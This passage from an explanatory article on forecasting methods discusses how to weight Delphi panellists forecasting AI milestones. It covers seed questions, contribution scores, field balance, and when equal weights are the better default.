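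Whether to drop weaker panellists depends on how much worse they are and how similar the panel's errors are. Suppose the five best members of a twelve-person panel have a typical error of 15 points and the other seven have 25. If all their errors are independent, the average of the whole panel has a typical error of 6.2 points and the average of the best five has 6.7, so the weaker panellists are worth keeping. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, the typical error is 12.5 points for the whole panel and 9.9 for the best five. The smaller group is then better because adding the other seven cancels much less error.

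These figures assume that the convener has identified the right five. In the invented eight-to-four panel, if all twelve people are equally skilled and the ranking is down to luck, the top five will include no safety researchers about 7% of the time and at most one about 42% of the time. The mean is 28% with one safety researcher and 20% with none, in which case the test has excluded a whole field by chance.

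Choosing people by individual accuracy can also remove someone whose errors offset everyone else's. Budescu and Chen (2015), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, therefore score each person's contribution as the difference between the crowd's accuracy with and without that person, averaged over many questions. They drop everyone who makes the crowd less accurate and weight the others by how much they improve it.

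The least accurate panellist can contribute the most to the accuracy of the group's average. For example, three panellists forecast a test score that turns out to be 60. Two say 70 and the third says 45, so their average is 61.7, with a squared error of 2.8. The third has the largest individual error, but leaving that person out would raise the average to 70 and the squared error to 100. Leaving out one of the other two would raise the squared error only to 6.25.

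Budescu and Chen tested the method on 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 current events. It did better than both equal weights and weights based on individual accuracy. They got similar results with economic forecasts collected by the European Central Bank, and concluded that the method worked by finding people who consistently outperformed the crowd.

A Delphi panel provides much less data, and a contribution score also depends on who else is on the panel. The person who said 45 would look much less useful among people who had all said 50. On a divided panel, a lone safety researcher may get a high score just for disagreeing in the right direction during a period of fast progress. If the convener adds five more safety researchers, each one's contribution may become small or negative, even though none of them has become less accurate.

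### Seed questions for an AI panel

AI tests are a convenient source of seed questions because companies release new systems often and the scores are numbers. A panel could forecast the best score on each of six tests three months ahead and have results before its last round. But a test on which systems already score 98% won't separate good forecasters from bad ones, and a panellist who has seen an unreleased result will forecast well because of access rather than judgment.

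The convener then has to check whether skill on these questions carries over to other subjects. One way is to split the seed questions by subject instead of at random. Suppose a panel answers 20 questions about test scores and 20 about adoption, incidents and policy, such as how many hospitals will buy a type of software or whether a legislature will pass a particular bill. The convener sets the weights using the first 20 and scores the weighted panel on the other 20. If it beats equal weights, the panellists with high weights have some general skill. If it beats equal weights only on new questions about test scores, the convener shouldn't use those weights to forecast a social outcome.

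The convener can run a similar check across time by setting weights on three-month questions and applying them to questions that resolve in one and two years. If the weights reduce the panel's error by 20% at three months, 10% at one year and 2% at two years, there is little reason to expect any benefit at fifteen years. If the reduction stays near 20%, that is encouraging, though it doesn't show that the skill extends to forecasts for 2040. The 2022 tournament is not very reassuring either, since accuracy on its early questions was almost unrelated to what people believed about long-term risk.

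The mix of seed questions can decide which field has more influence. Machine learning researchers may do better on questions about capabilities, because they know which systems are about to appear. Safety or policy researchers may do better on questions about incidents and laws. In an invented example, the better field on each kind of question averages a Brier score of 0.10, the other averages 0.20, and the convener weights each member of the eight-to-four panel by one divided by their Brier score.

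| Seed questions | Weight of each machine learning researcher | Weight of each safety researcher | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All about capabilities | 10 | 5 | 28.0% |
| Half of each kind | 6.7 | 6.7 | 33.3% |
| All about incidents and policy | 5 | 10 | 40.0% |

Changing the seed questions moves the forecast by 12 points, almost as much as reversing the eight-to-four split. This change is also harder for readers to notice, because the phrase "weighted by measured accuracy" sounds neutral.

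The seed questions should therefore cover the kinds of things the milestone depends on. If the milestone is AI passing a mathematics test by 2035, most of them should be about AI capabilities. For the earlier CT milestone, the convener would also need questions about regulators' decisions and hospitals' purchases. The convener should choose the mix before seeing any answers, publish it, and show what the forecast would have been if the weights had been based on each kind of question alone.

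Comparing panellists only with others in their own field is safer still. The convener fixes each field's total influence in advance, then uses the seed questions to divide it among that field's members. A good forecaster still counts for more than a poor one in the same field, but the choice of seed questions can't shift influence from machine learning to safety.

### When to keep equal weights

For most AI milestone panels, equal weights are the better default. With ten seed questions, one unlucky answer moved Mia's weight by 20 points, and many panels won't have even ten good questions. Rowe and Wright point out that past tasks may differ from the current one, that a good record may be luck, and that people may have learned since their last test. They add that when there is enough data to score experts well, a statistical model may forecast better than the experts.

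Testing also has drawbacks. Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, and Baret and colleagues warn that performance weights may alienate experts. A senior researcher who refuses to take a test may be one of the few people who know about an unpublished system, and losing that knowledge could harm the forecast more than better weights would improve it.

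Unequal weights are worth using when the panel has answered a few dozen varied seed questions, the same people do well on different kinds of question, and the weighted forecast beats the equal one on held-back questions that resemble the milestone. These conditions are most likely to be met for a milestone a year or two away. Testing can also fit into a Delphi study. Baret and colleagues describe a related method, IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), in which experts first answer the seed questions and the real questions alone. They then discuss the real questions and answer them again before the organisers apply the weights.

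A convener who uses weights should also publish the equally weighted result. For Mia, Noor and Omar, the two forecasts are 34% and 50%, and readers should know that the 16-point difference depends on ten seed questions.
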